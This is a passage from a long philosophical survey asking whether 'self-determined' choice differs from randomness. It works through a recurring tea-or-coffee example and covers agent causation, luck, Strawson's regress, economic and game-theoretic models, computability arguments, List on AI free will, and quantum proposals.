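These replies weaken the inference from "70% likely" to "out of her control". A good surgeon may be only 70% likely to succeed in a difficult operation, and we still credit the surgeon when the patient recovers. But the replies do not explain why Mara chose tea in replay 726 and coffee in replay 727. The agent-causalist can say only that she caused each choice. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and a believer in objective chance also cannot explain why an atom decayed at one moment and not another. But "she caused it" and "it happened by chance" fit the same replays, thoughts and brain states, and defenders of agent causation mostly distinguish the two by saying what agent causation is not.

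Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's contested theory of consciousness, gives a fuller account of the agent. It identifies consciousness with the causal power that a system has over itself as a whole, beyond that of its parts taken separately. Tononi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Only What Exists Can Cause* that only such a whole truly exists in its own right, and that only what truly exists can cause anything. On this theory, the true cause of a willed action is the conscious whole, not a collection of neurons.

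If the theory is correct, it rebuts the claim that Mara's neurons made the choice and she did not. The theory measures causal power by how one state of a system changes the probabilities of others, so a conscious whole could be the true cause of a choice whether it made that choice certain or only 70% likely. In the second case, Mara would be the true cause of the tea in one replay and of the coffee in another, but the theory would not explain why the replays differed.

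### Why tea rather than coffee

Mara likes the taste of tea, and coffee wakes her up. One morning she thinks about both and has tea. If someone asks why, she mentions the taste, which is a good answer. If she had chosen coffee, she would have mentioned waking up, which would have been a good answer too. But she would have had both reasons, at the same strength, whichever she chose. The contrast problem is that neither reason explains why she had tea rather than coffee.

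The philosopher Alfred Mele presents this objection as a problem of luck at the moment of decision. Suppose two possible worlds are exactly alike until Mara decides, and she picks tea in one and coffee in the other. The difference looks like luck, and Mele calls it present luck to distinguish it from luck in someone's upbringing. Two compatibilists, John Fischer and Manuel Vargas, offered libertarians help with this problem, but Kearns and Mele, in *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, find their help inadequate for libertarian purposes. This may be because a compatibilist can accept a choice that came from a sound process of reasoning, even one with some chance in it, while a libertarian needs it to have been up to Mara which of two open futures came about.

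Shabo reports that Ekstrom doubts free action needs a contrastive explanation. Ordinary explanations often aren't contrastive. A doctor can explain a man's lung cancer by his forty years of smoking, even though many people who smoke that long never get it. Similarly, Mara's taste for tea can explain why she had tea even if it did not guarantee that she would.

This protects the claim that she acted for a reason, but not the claim that something inside her determined the choice, because whatever determined it would also explain why she did not have coffee. A libertarian who gives up on answering the contrastive question may be able to keep free will, but should stop describing the choice as determined from inside.

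Kane's proposal that the woman who sees the attack is trying to make both choices at once partly answers this problem, because it gives her an active part in the outcome. But suppose someone applies for jobs in Leeds and Bristol, wants both, and a draw between the two employers decides which one she gets. If she gets the Leeds job, she got it by her own efforts and cannot complain that the move simply happened to her, yet she did not choose Leeds over Bristol. Kane can reply that his example has no outside lottery, because the undetermined process is the woman's own thinking. That makes the process hers, but it doesn't give her any more control over its outcome.

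Others accept some luck and try to limit it. Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, argues that if human decisions involve real chance, we must either give up free will or accept some randomness as part of it. Carstensen takes the second option and emphasizes decisions that change the decider's own motives. If Mara is tired of wavering every morning, she might decide to wean herself off coffee, and a few months later hardly ever want it. Chance may have played a part in that decision, but it plays a much smaller part in hundreds of later ones. So a person can have some control over her own randomness, and on this view free will comes in degrees. Carstensen grants that luck does not disappear, and the decision to give up coffee still faces the contrast problem.

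### The self that did the choosing

Even if something in Mara settles her choice, one can still ask how it came to be there, as Ayer did about character. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) builds an argument on this question that he thinks works whether determinism is true or false. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including their preferences, values and ideals. To be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for being that way, at least in some important respects. That requires having consciously chosen to be that way. But nobody can choose how to be without already having some principles to choose by. They would have to be responsible for those principles too, which means having chosen them by still earlier principles, and so on without end.

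Mara might have coffee because she cares about being alert at work. Perhaps she made herself care about it at twenty, when she resolved to be more ambitious. But she made that resolution because she already admired ambitious people, and she admired them because of her parents, her temperament or a book she happened to read. If she keeps tracing these reasons back, she reaches a time before she had chosen anything. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that how they try to change, and how well they succeed, depends on what they were already like. A random change in Mara's character would be no more her doing than an inherited trait.

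A defender of Mara's third account might say that the real Mara is separate from her character. Her desires and beliefs give her reasons for each drink, and then she decides. Strawson replies that the deciding self also decides as it does because of the way it is, or else partly by chance. The question about Mara's character then applies to her self too.

Nayakar and Srikanth face the same problem when they say that subjective variables control what physics leaves open. One can then ask whether earlier subjective facts fix the intention or nothing does, which repeats the original dilemma. They describe their proposal as only a partial solution to that dilemma.

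Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, disputes Strawson's requirement that responsible people have created themselves. He argues that common sense partly supports this requirement and partly contradicts it. For example, we may blame a cruel man less when we learn about his childhood, but we also blame cruel people every day without asking how they came to be cruel. If Hartman is right, Strawson cannot treat the requirement as obvious.

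Strawson also aims the regress only at the kind of responsibility that would make it intelligible for someone to deserve eternal torment in hell or eternal bliss in heaven. His argument assumes that people's characters largely settle what they do. Mara's choice can be determined from inside even if she had no say in what the inside was like, just as a key opens a lock because of its shape although it did not cut itself. The regress does, however, threaten the stronger idea of self-determination, in which nothing outside her and no chance event settles the choice.

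In *Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will, and Self-Causation*, Masi (2023) thinks the usual argument against free will overlooks a third possibility besides determinism and chance, which is that an event can cause itself. He finds this idea in Spinoza and Whitehead, among others. In his view, a quantum event that nobody can predict from outside may be "self-determined from the inside". He thinks this also removes the problem of luck, because the will is the random event itself and does not depend on it.

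Two of Masi's examples are meant to show that purpose can look like chance. An encrypted picture looks like noise to anyone without the key. In any long English text, about 12.7% of the letters are e's, so someone who knew no English might take the writer for a random process. Both examples show that unpredictability does not prove the absence of a will. But anyone with the key can recover the picture, and anyone who knows which word the writer has in mind can predict where the e will come. In each case, something other than the outcome explains it. Masi, however, denies that the will is a hidden variable of this sort and says it needs no reason or motive beyond itself.

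So the examples do not illustrate self-causation. Masi claims only that quantum mechanics permits his interpretation, not that it gives evidence of free will. He may be right, but that does not answer the critic's complaint that the interpretation adds nothing to the word "random". His account would also let an atom choose when to give off light, so, like Whitehead's, it does not set Mara's choice apart.

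### Reasons that came from elsewhere

Compatibilists can avoid this objection by holding that a person's reasons determine the choice. Suppose that Mara has an early meeting, wants to be alert for it and believes that coffee will help, and that these facts settle what she drinks. She then has coffee in every replay of that morning. The same facts explain why she had coffee rather than tea, and if someone had cancelled the meeting she would have had tea. An observer who has never seen her calendar still sees an unpredictable mix of drinks, so her choice looks random from outside even though her own deliberation determines it from inside.

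The difficulty now is where the reasons came from. Under determinism they follow from the distant past, as the choice does, so the consequence argument applies to both. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) describes how philosophers respond to the argument. Libertarians and sceptics about free will both accept it, but libertarians conclude that determinism is false, while sceptics conclude that nobody is free. Some compatibilists can accept it too. They concede that determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise, but hold that moral responsibility, with whatever freedom it requires, would survive.

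Strawson thinks that compatibilists have no answer to his regress, and that many have never claimed to have one. They say ultimate responsibility could not apply to anything real and so is not worth worrying about. In a later paper, *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson sympathetically states their view that a normal adult who acts under no compulsion is already fully responsible and that the word "ultimate" adds nothing. He agrees that this is true in an important sense, but denies that it captures the responsibility most people believe they have.

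On the compatibilist's account, Mara's choice is determined from inside, by her deliberation, but that deliberation is part of a chain of causes that began before her birth. Whether this counts as self-determination depends on whether the chain has to start with her. If it does, the compatibilist avoids the charge of renaming randomness only by giving up the self-determination that the libertarian wanted.

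### What would make it more than a new name

If "self-determined" is to mean more than "random", whatever settles Mara's choice should at least explain why she took this option rather than another. Her taste for tea does not explain why she chose tea if it was just as strong in the replays where she had coffee. Her choice is explained if she noticed that the coffee had gone stale and she dislikes stale coffee.

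The choice should also depend on her reasons, as later compatibilists require, so that different reasons would have led to a different choice or at least made one much more likely. The sleep rule fails this test if a short night acts through her brain chemistry regardless of what she thinks about coffee. But passing the test does not rule out chance. If her choices came from a wheel of fortune in her head, with a segment for each drink sized by the strength of her reasons for it, they would follow her reasons over time, and each would still come from a spin.

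Someone who knew the inner facts should also be able to predict the choice better than the outside observer can. The observer gives coffee a 30% chance every day. A friend who knows about the meeting and how Mara feels about being sleepy in meetings can be nearly certain she will choose coffee. If a coin flip in her brain made the choice, even complete knowledge of her beforehand would leave the chance at 30%.

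Some agent-causalists reject this last requirement. On a view like O'Connor's, everything true of Mara before she chooses may leave a 70% chance that she chooses tea, and nobody who knew all of it could predict her choice any better. Libertarians do not see this as a defect, because if her past and her state of mind made tea certain, something earlier would have fixed the choice. On the view that Buchak leaves open, complete knowledge of these facts would not give even the 70% probability. An agent-causalist can still say that an inner fact settles the choice, namely that Mara causes it. But that fact does not exist until she chooses, so nobody could use it to predict what she will do.

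The agent-causalist's case then depends on "Mara chose tea" explaining the tea in a way that "the wheel stopped at tea" does not, although everything before the choice was the same in both cases. Many people find this difference obvious when they think about their own choices. Van Inwagen also believes that such choices are up to the people who make them, but he says he has no idea how they could be.

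## Mathematical models of determined choosers who look random

If something in Mara fixes her drink before she chooses it, every replay of a morning ends the same way, and van Inwagen's mystery does not arise. This does not explain why an observer can do no better than predict a 70% chance of tea. The observer must lack either some fact about her or the computing power to use the available facts, and exact models exist for both cases.

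In the BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?* (1951), Alan Turing argued that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, yet a program completely determines what a computer does. One solution would be to let the machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing thought this unnecessary, because it is not hard to design a machine that looks random to people who don't know how it is built. Turing (1950) had already pointed out that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it contains a random element, since a machine whose choices follow the digits of π looks much the same as one that does.

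Turing took no position on whether people have free will, but he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine "had originated something". *Turing and Free Will* takes this remark as pointing to a new form of compatibilism, in which a thing's freedom depends partly on an onlooker's reaction, as Turing thought its intelligence does. On that view, a machine could lose its freedom when an onlooker reads its program, which is hard to accept if freedom is a power that the machine has.

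### Facts that the observer lacks

In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley imagines building a machine of Turing's kind in stages. It starts as a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks the tea or leaves it. If a wheel inside makes it drink every second time, an observer soon notices. A second wheel that reverses the decision every seventh time makes the pattern much harder to spot. With ten wheels of ten settings each, the machine has ten billion possible internal states.

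Hadley also suggests taking numbers from a quantum device, which physicists generally regard as a source of objective chance, and cutting them into the teeth of a wheel. The wheel then determines every drink, but the record of drinks has all the statistical properties of the quantum device's output. He concludes that nobody could tell from an agent's decisions whether they were deterministic. He allows one exception in physics, where theorems about hidden variables rule out some kinds of concealed mechanism for pairs of widely separated particles, but he sees no sign that anything similar happens in people's heads.

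Hadley's conclusion holds for any finite record, because someone can always build a machine that contains a copy of it. But such a machine does not explain where the record came from. In his example, the numbers came from chance events that happened before anyone cut the wheel's teeth.

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose Mara has memorised a seed of 128 binary digits. Each morning she puts the seed and the date through a cipher, which gives her a number between 0 and 1. She has tea if the number is below 0.7 and coffee if it isn't. Anyone who knows the procedure and the seed can predict all her choices. Someone who knows the procedure and has watched her for years, but doesn't have the seed, can still do no better than guess tea every day.

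Cryptographers have an exact definition of "looks random". A generator meets it if no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses noticeably better than guessing. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that a generator meets this definition exactly when no procedure that runs in a reasonable time can guess the next digit from the preceding ones noticeably more than half the time.

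The definition limits the observer's computing time. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds of 128 binary digits, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Someone with unlimited time could do it, so Mara looks random only to observers with limited computing time. Nobody has proved that generators meeting the definition exist. They would not exist if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), which mathematicians have neither proved nor ruled out.

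### Reasons that the observer cannot see

The random utility model, which economists use routinely, is closer to an ordinary choice than a cipher is. In this model Mara always takes the drink that is worth more to her at that moment, and the probabilities come from what the analyst doesn't know.

Suppose an analyst works out, from the facts they can see, that tea is worth 0.85 more to Mara than coffee on some scale. Things the analyst can't see also matter to her, such as how she slept or what she ate the night before. Let d be the amount by which these unseen things favour coffee on a particular morning. She has tea whenever d is less than 0.85. On Monday d is 0.3, so she has tea, and on Tuesday it is 1.2, so she has coffee.

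The analyst cannot see d but can assume that it follows some distribution, usually the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which the probability that d is below x equals 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For x = 0.85, e⁻ˣ is about 0.43, so the probability is 1/1.43, or 70%. The analyst therefore predicts tea with a probability of 70%, although the values of the two drinks to Mara determine her choice every morning.

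The economist Daniel McFadden gave the model its standard form in the 1970s and used it to forecast what share of commuters would take a new railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. He predicted 6.3%, the official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed much the same mathematics in 1927 to describe fluctuations in a person's judgement. The formula is the same whether d stands for facts the analyst hasn't collected, for passing moods or for objective chance in Mara's brain, so good forecasts are no evidence for one of these over another.

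The 70% also reflects both Mara's preference and the analyst's ignorance. If the analyst learns how she slept, the unseen part varies less. If it varies half as widely, and the visible facts on some morning still favour tea by 0.85, the probability of tea rises to 85%, although Mara likes tea no better than before. An analyst who could see everything would give tea a probability of either 0% or 100% each morning, provided that nothing in d is objective chance.

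Hadley uses a similar chooser, a program that decides whether to take a second biscuit. It weighs hunger, manners and the time until dinner, adds them up to a score between 0 and 1, and takes the biscuit if the score reaches 0.5. A programmer can make the program less predictable by drawing the threshold at random or by adding more hidden inputs, and an outside observer could not tell which method was used. Hadley grants that this is not yet free will, and adds a goal he calls independence. The program satisfies this goal by making it more attractive to leave the biscuit when someone asks, "Did you have to take the biscuit?" By the same mechanism, an agent that always signs its name with the right hand will sometimes use the left to show that it can.

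This neatly models one thing people mean by "I could have done otherwise", that they would have acted differently if someone had challenged them. Libertarians mean that they could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, with the same challenge or none. Hadley replies that ordinary people never meant that, since no one could have experienced returning to exactly the same state. That is a good reason to doubt that experience supports the libertarian claim, but the claim could still be true.

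### Two players with private bonuses

Some situations require a chooser to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, Mara and Ben each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. Mara wins both coins if they match, and Ben wins both if they differ. If Ben notices that Mara favours heads, he will play tails. Game theorists' solution is for both to play heads with a probability of one half, since neither can then gain by playing differently.

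Oddly, this solution gives Mara no reason to toss a coin. If Ben plays heads half the time, she does equally well whatever she does. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that she doesn't need to toss one.

He supposed that each player has a slight preference for one side of the coin, which varies from round to round and which only that player knows. We can treat this preference as a bonus for playing heads, equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1 pence. If Mara's bonus in some round is −0.04, she would pay 0.04 pence to avoid playing heads. Each player plays heads exactly when their own bonus is positive.

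The rule suits Mara because Ben's bonus is positive half the time, so as far as she knows he is equally likely to play heads or tails. Whichever she plays, she wins a penny half the time and loses one half the time, which averages to zero. Only her bonus makes a difference, so heads is better for her exactly when her bonus is positive. The same reasoning applies to Ben. Each player's choice is therefore completely determined by their own bonus, but the other player can only predict it with 50:50 odds.

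No other pair of rules is stable. If Mara believed that Ben played heads 51% of the time, heads would be worth 0.04 pence more to her than tails, before counting her bonus. She would then play heads whenever her bonus was above −0.04 pence, which happens 70% of the time, and Ben could exploit this by playing tails.

However small the bonuses are, even if they never exceed a millionth of a penny, the players still play heads half the time. Harsanyi proved a similar result for almost all games. Where the standard solution is for players to choose at random, players who follow fixed rules and have tiny private bonuses will make each choice with nearly the same probabilities as in that solution, and the difference shrinks to zero as the bonuses do.

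Game theorists call this the purification theorem. It proves that the same act can be determined for the chooser and random for everyone else, and it gives the chooser a reason for each act. But the theorem assumes the bonuses without explaining them, and it requires them to be hard to guess. If Mara likes heads on sunny days, Ben can predict her choice by looking out of the window. Unlike people in experiments who try to produce random sequences, Mara follows her preference and doesn't have to try to be unpredictable.

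### Where the information comes from

Bits measure how much information in a model is hidden from the observer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more. If tea has a probability of 70%, each tea carries 0.515 bits and each coffee 1.737. Mara's record of 700 teas and 300 coffees carries 360 + 521, or about 881 bits.

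Suppose the observer learns the sleep rule. The rule fits in one sentence, but the observer still needs a list of which nights were short, and that list holds 881 bits, as many as the list of her cups. The short nights may have a cause of their own, such as a neighbour's dog that barked on those 300 nights, but a list of the nights it barked would also hold 881 bits.

The seed does give a shorter description of the record, but only once the record is long enough. To reproduce the record, someone needs the 128 bits of the seed and a description of the cipher, which might take a few thousand more. That is longer than the record of 1,000 mornings, which holds about 880 bits. But the description stays the same length, while the observer's record grows by 0.88 bits a day. After thirty years the record holds about 9,700 bits, and the seed and the cipher can still reproduce all of it. After only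 about 145 mornings (128 ÷ 0.88), the record will normally fit just one seed, though finding that seed would take the trillions of years mentioned above.

A biased coin in Mara's brain would differ from both. If its tosses are objectively random, they create about 0.88 bits of information every morning that did not exist in any form the night before. Mara's third account, on which she picks her drink by an act of will, also implies new information each morning. On that account the information comes from her, but counting bits cannot confirm this.

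The hidden-rule and seed models leave a similar question open at an earlier point. If Mara chose the seed herself using a rule, one can ask where the rule came from, and if she typed digits at random, one can ask what made her fingers move as they did. This is Strawson's regress applied to the seed instead of to a person's character.

### Forecasts that the chooser can defy

An observer who knows Mara's seed can predict her only while keeping the prediction from her. In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, examined what happens when the predictor tells the chooser. His paper in the journal *Mind*, "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", made a more exact argument from the point discussed above in connection with Planck, that people can read a forecast and defy it.

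A determined chooser with two options can respond to an announced forecast in four ways. Mara may drink tea whatever the forecast says, or coffee whatever it says, and in either case one of the two possible forecasts would be right. If she is suggestible and drinks whatever the forecast names, both would be right, and if she is contrary and drinks the other, neither would be. The contrary Mara's choice is still determined, so an observer who kept the forecast in a sealed envelope could be right every morning, but any forecast announced to her would be wrong.

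MacKay's argument also covers the suggestible Mara. Suppose the forecaster allows for the effect of the announcement and tells her "tea", and that she will have tea if she believes it. She would then be right to believe the forecast. But if she did not believe it, her brain would be in a different state, she might have coffee, and she would have been right to doubt it. So she would not be mistaken to reject this forecast, whereas everyone else would be mistaken to reject the sealed one. MacKay concluded that, until she decides, the outcome is logically open for her even if her brain is a deterministic machine.

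A determinist can correctly reply that whether Mara will believe the forecast is also fixed, and that the observer knows this too. MacKay did not need to deny it. But an outcome can be open for her in this sense without originating with her.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) models the contrary chooser as a computer program that reads any prediction about itself and does the opposite. It follows that no algorithm can predict every agent's behaviour, so an agent's behaviour may look random when it isn't. The paper also argues that if everything physics can directly reach in an agent is computable, the part of the agent that recognises its own situation must lie beyond the physical in some sense. This does not follow from the contrary program, which is only a few lines long and can run on any laptop.

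In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd reaches a related result without going beyond physics. He treats a chooser as a computer program that receives a description of a problem and either answers yes or no or runs forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no general method can determine, for every chooser, whether it will reach a decision, let alone what that decision will be.

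Since real choosers run out of time, Lloyd adds a version with a deadline. Each program gets a certain number of steps, and silence counts as "no". Any general method that always predicts the programs' answers correctly must sometimes take more steps than the program it is predicting. If a predictor never needed more steps, someone could write a contrary program that takes a number, uses the predictor to find how the program with that number would answer the problem with that number, and gives the opposite answer. The contrary program has a number too, perhaps 57. On problem 57, it would give the opposite of its own predicted answer, so the predictor would be wrong.

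Lloyd thinks people feel free because a chooser cannot in general know her decision without going through the process of deciding, or something at least as long. He proposes a test that the chooser takes herself. Does she make decisions? Does she make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can she model her own behaviour and other people's, at least in part? Can she predict her own decisions in advance? Anything that can honestly answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system comes close to passing, and that it need not be conscious to do so.

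The theorem proves less than this argument needs. It shows only that any method that works for every program is sometimes slow, which implies nothing about how hard a particular person is to predict. Lloyd's own example illustrates this. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could go through the same steps and finish first. And a chooser may be unable to foresee her own decision even though it doesn't look at all random to anyone else. Lloyd explains how a choice looks from inside, in the sense of the chooser's own awareness, but not why Mara's record looks like a series of coin flips.

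### Predictable only by a copy

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram had earlier suggested that human freedom comes from what he calls computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be next year without following every molecule in it, but some processes have no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what they will do is to go through all the steps. Wolfram thought the brain was probably like this. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that irreducibility explains why people seem free but not whether they are.

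Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, accept this objection and look for something related that would bear on actual freedom. They imagine a cook named John, who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. Some days he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Other days he makes pho in memory of their travels in Vietnam. One evening scientists scan John and his flat down to the last detail. They lock the scan in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will have for breakfast. Later they open the safe and show him that the computer was right. They tell him that his thoughts that morning had nothing to do with his choice, because his physical state the night before had settled everything.

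Krumm and Müller think the scientists are wrong. In their view, what matters is what the computer had to do to get the right answer, not whether it finished before or after breakfast. If it could find the answer by some unrelated method, John's grief was not needed. If every successful method had to reproduce his memories and feelings step by step, then his thoughts also produced the answer inside the safe. In that case John, understood as that pattern of thoughts and not as a particular lump of matter, was the source of the breakfast in both places. They call this computational sourcehood.

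To define it exactly, Krumm and Müller compare John to a program and the computer in the safe to a universal machine, which can run any program from a description of it. The universal machines in textbooks copy each step of the program. They conjecture that for a large class of programs, every universal machine has to do this. There must be exceptions, since a machine could skip the search in a program that spends hours looking for a huge prime number and then prints nothing.

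It is hard to say when one machine contains a copy of another. It is not enough that some simple procedure can read John's states off the states of the machine in the safe. Suppose that machine is only a clock that makes one mark for every step. A simple procedure with a description of how John works built in could simulate one step of John for each mark. It would run quickly and give John's state correctly, but the clock contains nothing of John, because the procedure does all the computing.

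They can also miss John when he is present. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates him faithfully but keeps his memory encrypted, decrypting only the piece it needs at each step. The machine contains all of John, but no simple reader could find him.

They therefore propose instead that a small change in John's state should correspond to a small change in the state of the machine that copies him. The clock fails this test because changing one digit in John's memory can mean jumping to a vastly different time. But they have no general definition of a "small" change and leave their conjecture unproved.

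Even so, computational sourcehood is the best candidate in this literature for an exact definition of "the choice came from the agent". It separates two cases that look the same in Mara's record. If the sleep rule is true, a friend with her sleep data can predict every drink without reproducing any of her thoughts, so her deliberation was unnecessary. If nobody could predict her choices without weighing up tea and coffee the way she does, her deliberation was necessary.

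The definition is too broad, though. Mara's cipher would probably satisfy it as well as John's memories do, since it is hard to see how anyone could get the right drinks without carrying out the cipher, and no one would call the cipher her will. Krumm and Müller deliberately leave out human traits such as conscious deliberation. John's case is persuasive because the steps a predictor has to copy include missing his wife, and their definition doesn't require anything like that. They also don't explain, or claim to explain, how John came to be as he is.

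### Later attempts

Several more recent papers try to tie agency more closely to the limits of computation. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) argues that autonomy implies undecidability, meaning that no general procedure can answer every question about what an autonomous system will do. It proposes a richer kind of sourcehood, in which the agent adapts its processing to its goals and channels energy into keeping itself going. On this account, artificial systems have only a structural imitation of agency. But undecidability concerns infinite sets of questions. For any finite set, such as what Mara will drink on each of 1,000 mornings, some table lists the right answers, so undecidability can't be what makes those choices hers.

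*Computational free will as global selection* (2026) gives a formal definition with six conditions. The circumstances before a choice must leave at least two options open, and both options must fit with everything else. The choice must pick out exactly one option and leave a record that lets anyone check which one it was. No fast procedure may be able to work out the choice beforehand. The definition distinguishes a choice that nothing fixed in advance from one that was fixed but is too hard to compute in time. Mara's cipher is the second kind, because its output is fixed in advance but, if the cipher is sound, no fast procedure can predict it without the seed.

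*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) likewise starts from a model of agency and derives consequences from it, rather than trying to derive agency from computational difficulty. One result is that P and NP differ, but only if the paper's axioms are true, so it doesn't solve the P versus NP problem or show that such agents exist.

Jérôme Clech's *Ontological free will as incompressible information adjunction* (2026) describes a situation before an act in which several futures are possible and nothing in the situation singles one out. For example, suppose two identical cups sit on a perfectly symmetrical tray. A rule that treats identical things alike cannot pick one cup, so picking one adds information that the situation did not contain. In Clech's model, no computable function predicts the act, however much time it has. Clech says the formalism does not prove that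 human beings fit it. The coin in Mara's brain also adds information that did not exist before, so the model defines precisely what the libertarian needs but does not show that a will supplies it.

### Free will without unpredictability

These authors, like Turing, connect freedom with the failure of prediction. The philosopher Christian List thinks this is a mistake. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that AI systems can in principle have free will, and that nobody needs to look for randomness in them to find out whether they do. His three conditions are that the system acts on something like beliefs and goals, that it has alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

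List argues that a computer can have alternatives even if its program fixes every step, because what is possible depends on the level at which one describes a system. At seven in the morning, Mara likes tea, wants to wake up and hasn't decided what to drink. A huge number of arrangements of her neurons are compatible with that state of mind, and some lead to tea while others lead to coffee. Her exact physical state allows only one drink, but her state of mind allows both. List holds that what her state of mind allows is what matters for free will, because beliefs and choices belong to that level of description. He says the same about an AI system and its program.

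This has the same mathematical form as the random utility model, in which a coarse description leaves out the detail that determines the choice. But List thinks the open alternatives reflect more than ignorance of that detail. If the best explanation of someone's behaviour has to treat her as choosing between options, he takes that as evidence that the options are real. A critic can accept that the best explanation treats Mara as choosing and still object that she has no say in which arrangement her neurons are in, so whether she chooses tea or coffee is no more up to her than the analyst's d.

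List's conditions are meant to exclude simple machines. One could describe a chess program as an agent that wants to win, but describing it as a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position explains its behavior just as well, so he does not credit it with free will. He would credit a system with free will only if describing it as a chooser clearly explained its behavior better, as it usually does for people and may do for some complex AI systems.

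A choice does not have to be unpredictable to be free. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still thinks the choice is fully his. By the same standard, if Mara had tea on all 1,000 mornings because she saw no point in coffee, any observer could predict her next cup, and she would be choosing it just as freely.

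## Proposals that treat quantum randomness as choice

List's friends can predict his drink because they know his reasons. Other writers look for free will in quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, where no amount of knowledge seems to help a predictor. They propose that what an observer calls a chance event is a choice for the thing it happens to.

The simplest case is a measurement with two possible results. When a physicist measures an electron's spin along a chosen direction, such as the vertical, she finds either "up" or "down" and never anything in between. Suppose she has prepared an electron whose spin points about 66 degrees from the vertical. Quantum theory assigns a number to each result, here 0.837 to up and 0.548 to down. According to the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the square of each number is the probability of that result, so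 she will find up 70% of the time and down 30%. If she measures along the direction the spin points instead, she will find up every time.

If an electron like this determined Mara's drink each morning, with up for tea and down for coffee, her record would look the same. But the 70% would mean something different from the economist's 70%. In the economist's case, the analyst could predict her drink better after learning how she had slept. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the electron's probabilities are objective chances, and there is nothing more to learn about the electron that would improve the prediction.

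Some physicists reject this reading. In Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's version of quantum theory, the exact positions of particles fix every result. Bell's theorem restricts this possibility but does not exclude it. In the many-worlds version, both results occur. Treating quantum randomness as choice generally requires setting both versions aside.

### Knowing the state and knowing the outcome

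A physicist can be uncertain about an electron in two ways. If a machine emits electrons whose spins all point right, their state is pure, meaning that the description is as complete as quantum theory allows. A second machine might toss a coin for each electron and emit it with spin up or down accordingly. Someone who cannot see the coin describes these electrons with a mixed state, a list of possible states with a probability for each. Vertical measurements give "up" half the time for either beam, but horizontal measurements give "right" every time for the first beam and only half the time for the second. Seeing the coin would remove the uncertainty about the second beam's vertical results, but no comparable information would remove it for the first.

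In *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020, published in a book in 2022), D'Ariano and Faggin build a theory of consciousness on this distinction. They propose that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information. They argue that this information must be quantum, because nobody can share an experience even in principle, while people can copy ordinary information freely. They also argue that the system's quantum state must be pure, because a person has one definite experience at a time and not a spread of possible ones. An outsider, who lacks the experience, can generally assign only a mixed state. They illustrate this with a coin lying heads up under someone's hand, which an onlooker can describe only as equally likely to be heads or tails.

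In their theory, conscious states change in steps, each with several possible outcomes, and the outcome that occurs is the system's free will. They call a will free if outsiders' lack of knowledge cannot explain why it is unpredictable to them. The outcome is random to everyone else but "precisely known" to the conscious system.

It matters when the system knows the outcome. Suppose Mara's mind is in a pure state like the tilted electron's, and she experiences this state completely. She then knows more than any onlooker, but her state still gives tea a probability of only 70%. Lifting the hand from the coin reveals heads, whereas experiencing the tilted state leaves both drinks possible. She knows the outcome for certain only after it has happened, when anyone who sees her cup knows it too. The coin therefore illustrates the outsider's ignorance of her state, but not the freedom of her choice,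 which by their definition has nothing to do with ignorance.

D'Ariano and Faggin could answer that the system produces the outcome rather than discovering it. They describe the outcome as a change in the agent's experience that depends on its earlier experiences, and they allow for a stage of intention in which the agent understands which action it is taking. This interpretation is coherent, but the probabilities in their equations come from the state and from what the senses and memory supply, which are the same whether the outcome is tea or coffee. Nothing they describe inside the system before the outcome would explain why it was tea rather than coffee.

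They also suggest experiments, one of which would use people's memory of brief experiences to estimate the size of the quantum system involved. This relies on the limit quantum theory sets on how accurately anyone can record and recreate an unknown state. For the smallest system, the average accuracy is at most 2/3 with one copy of the state and 11/12 with ten. A result that fitted such a limit would be interesting evidence about experience, but it would not show whether the experience selected an outcome.

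### The internal perspective

In *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020), the physicist Igor Salom states the claim about inside and outside more directly. He thinks that an agent's actions can be free when seen from inside, and that quantum randomness is how this freedom appears in an outsider's mathematics. The Born rule would limit her, but he thinks it leaves her plenty of room, since a thousand coin tosses can produce a huge number of sequences that all look fair. Mara's 700 teas and 300 coffees could have come in more than 10²⁶³ different orders. A further problem is whether a will could pick one of these orders and still reliably keep to the proportions.

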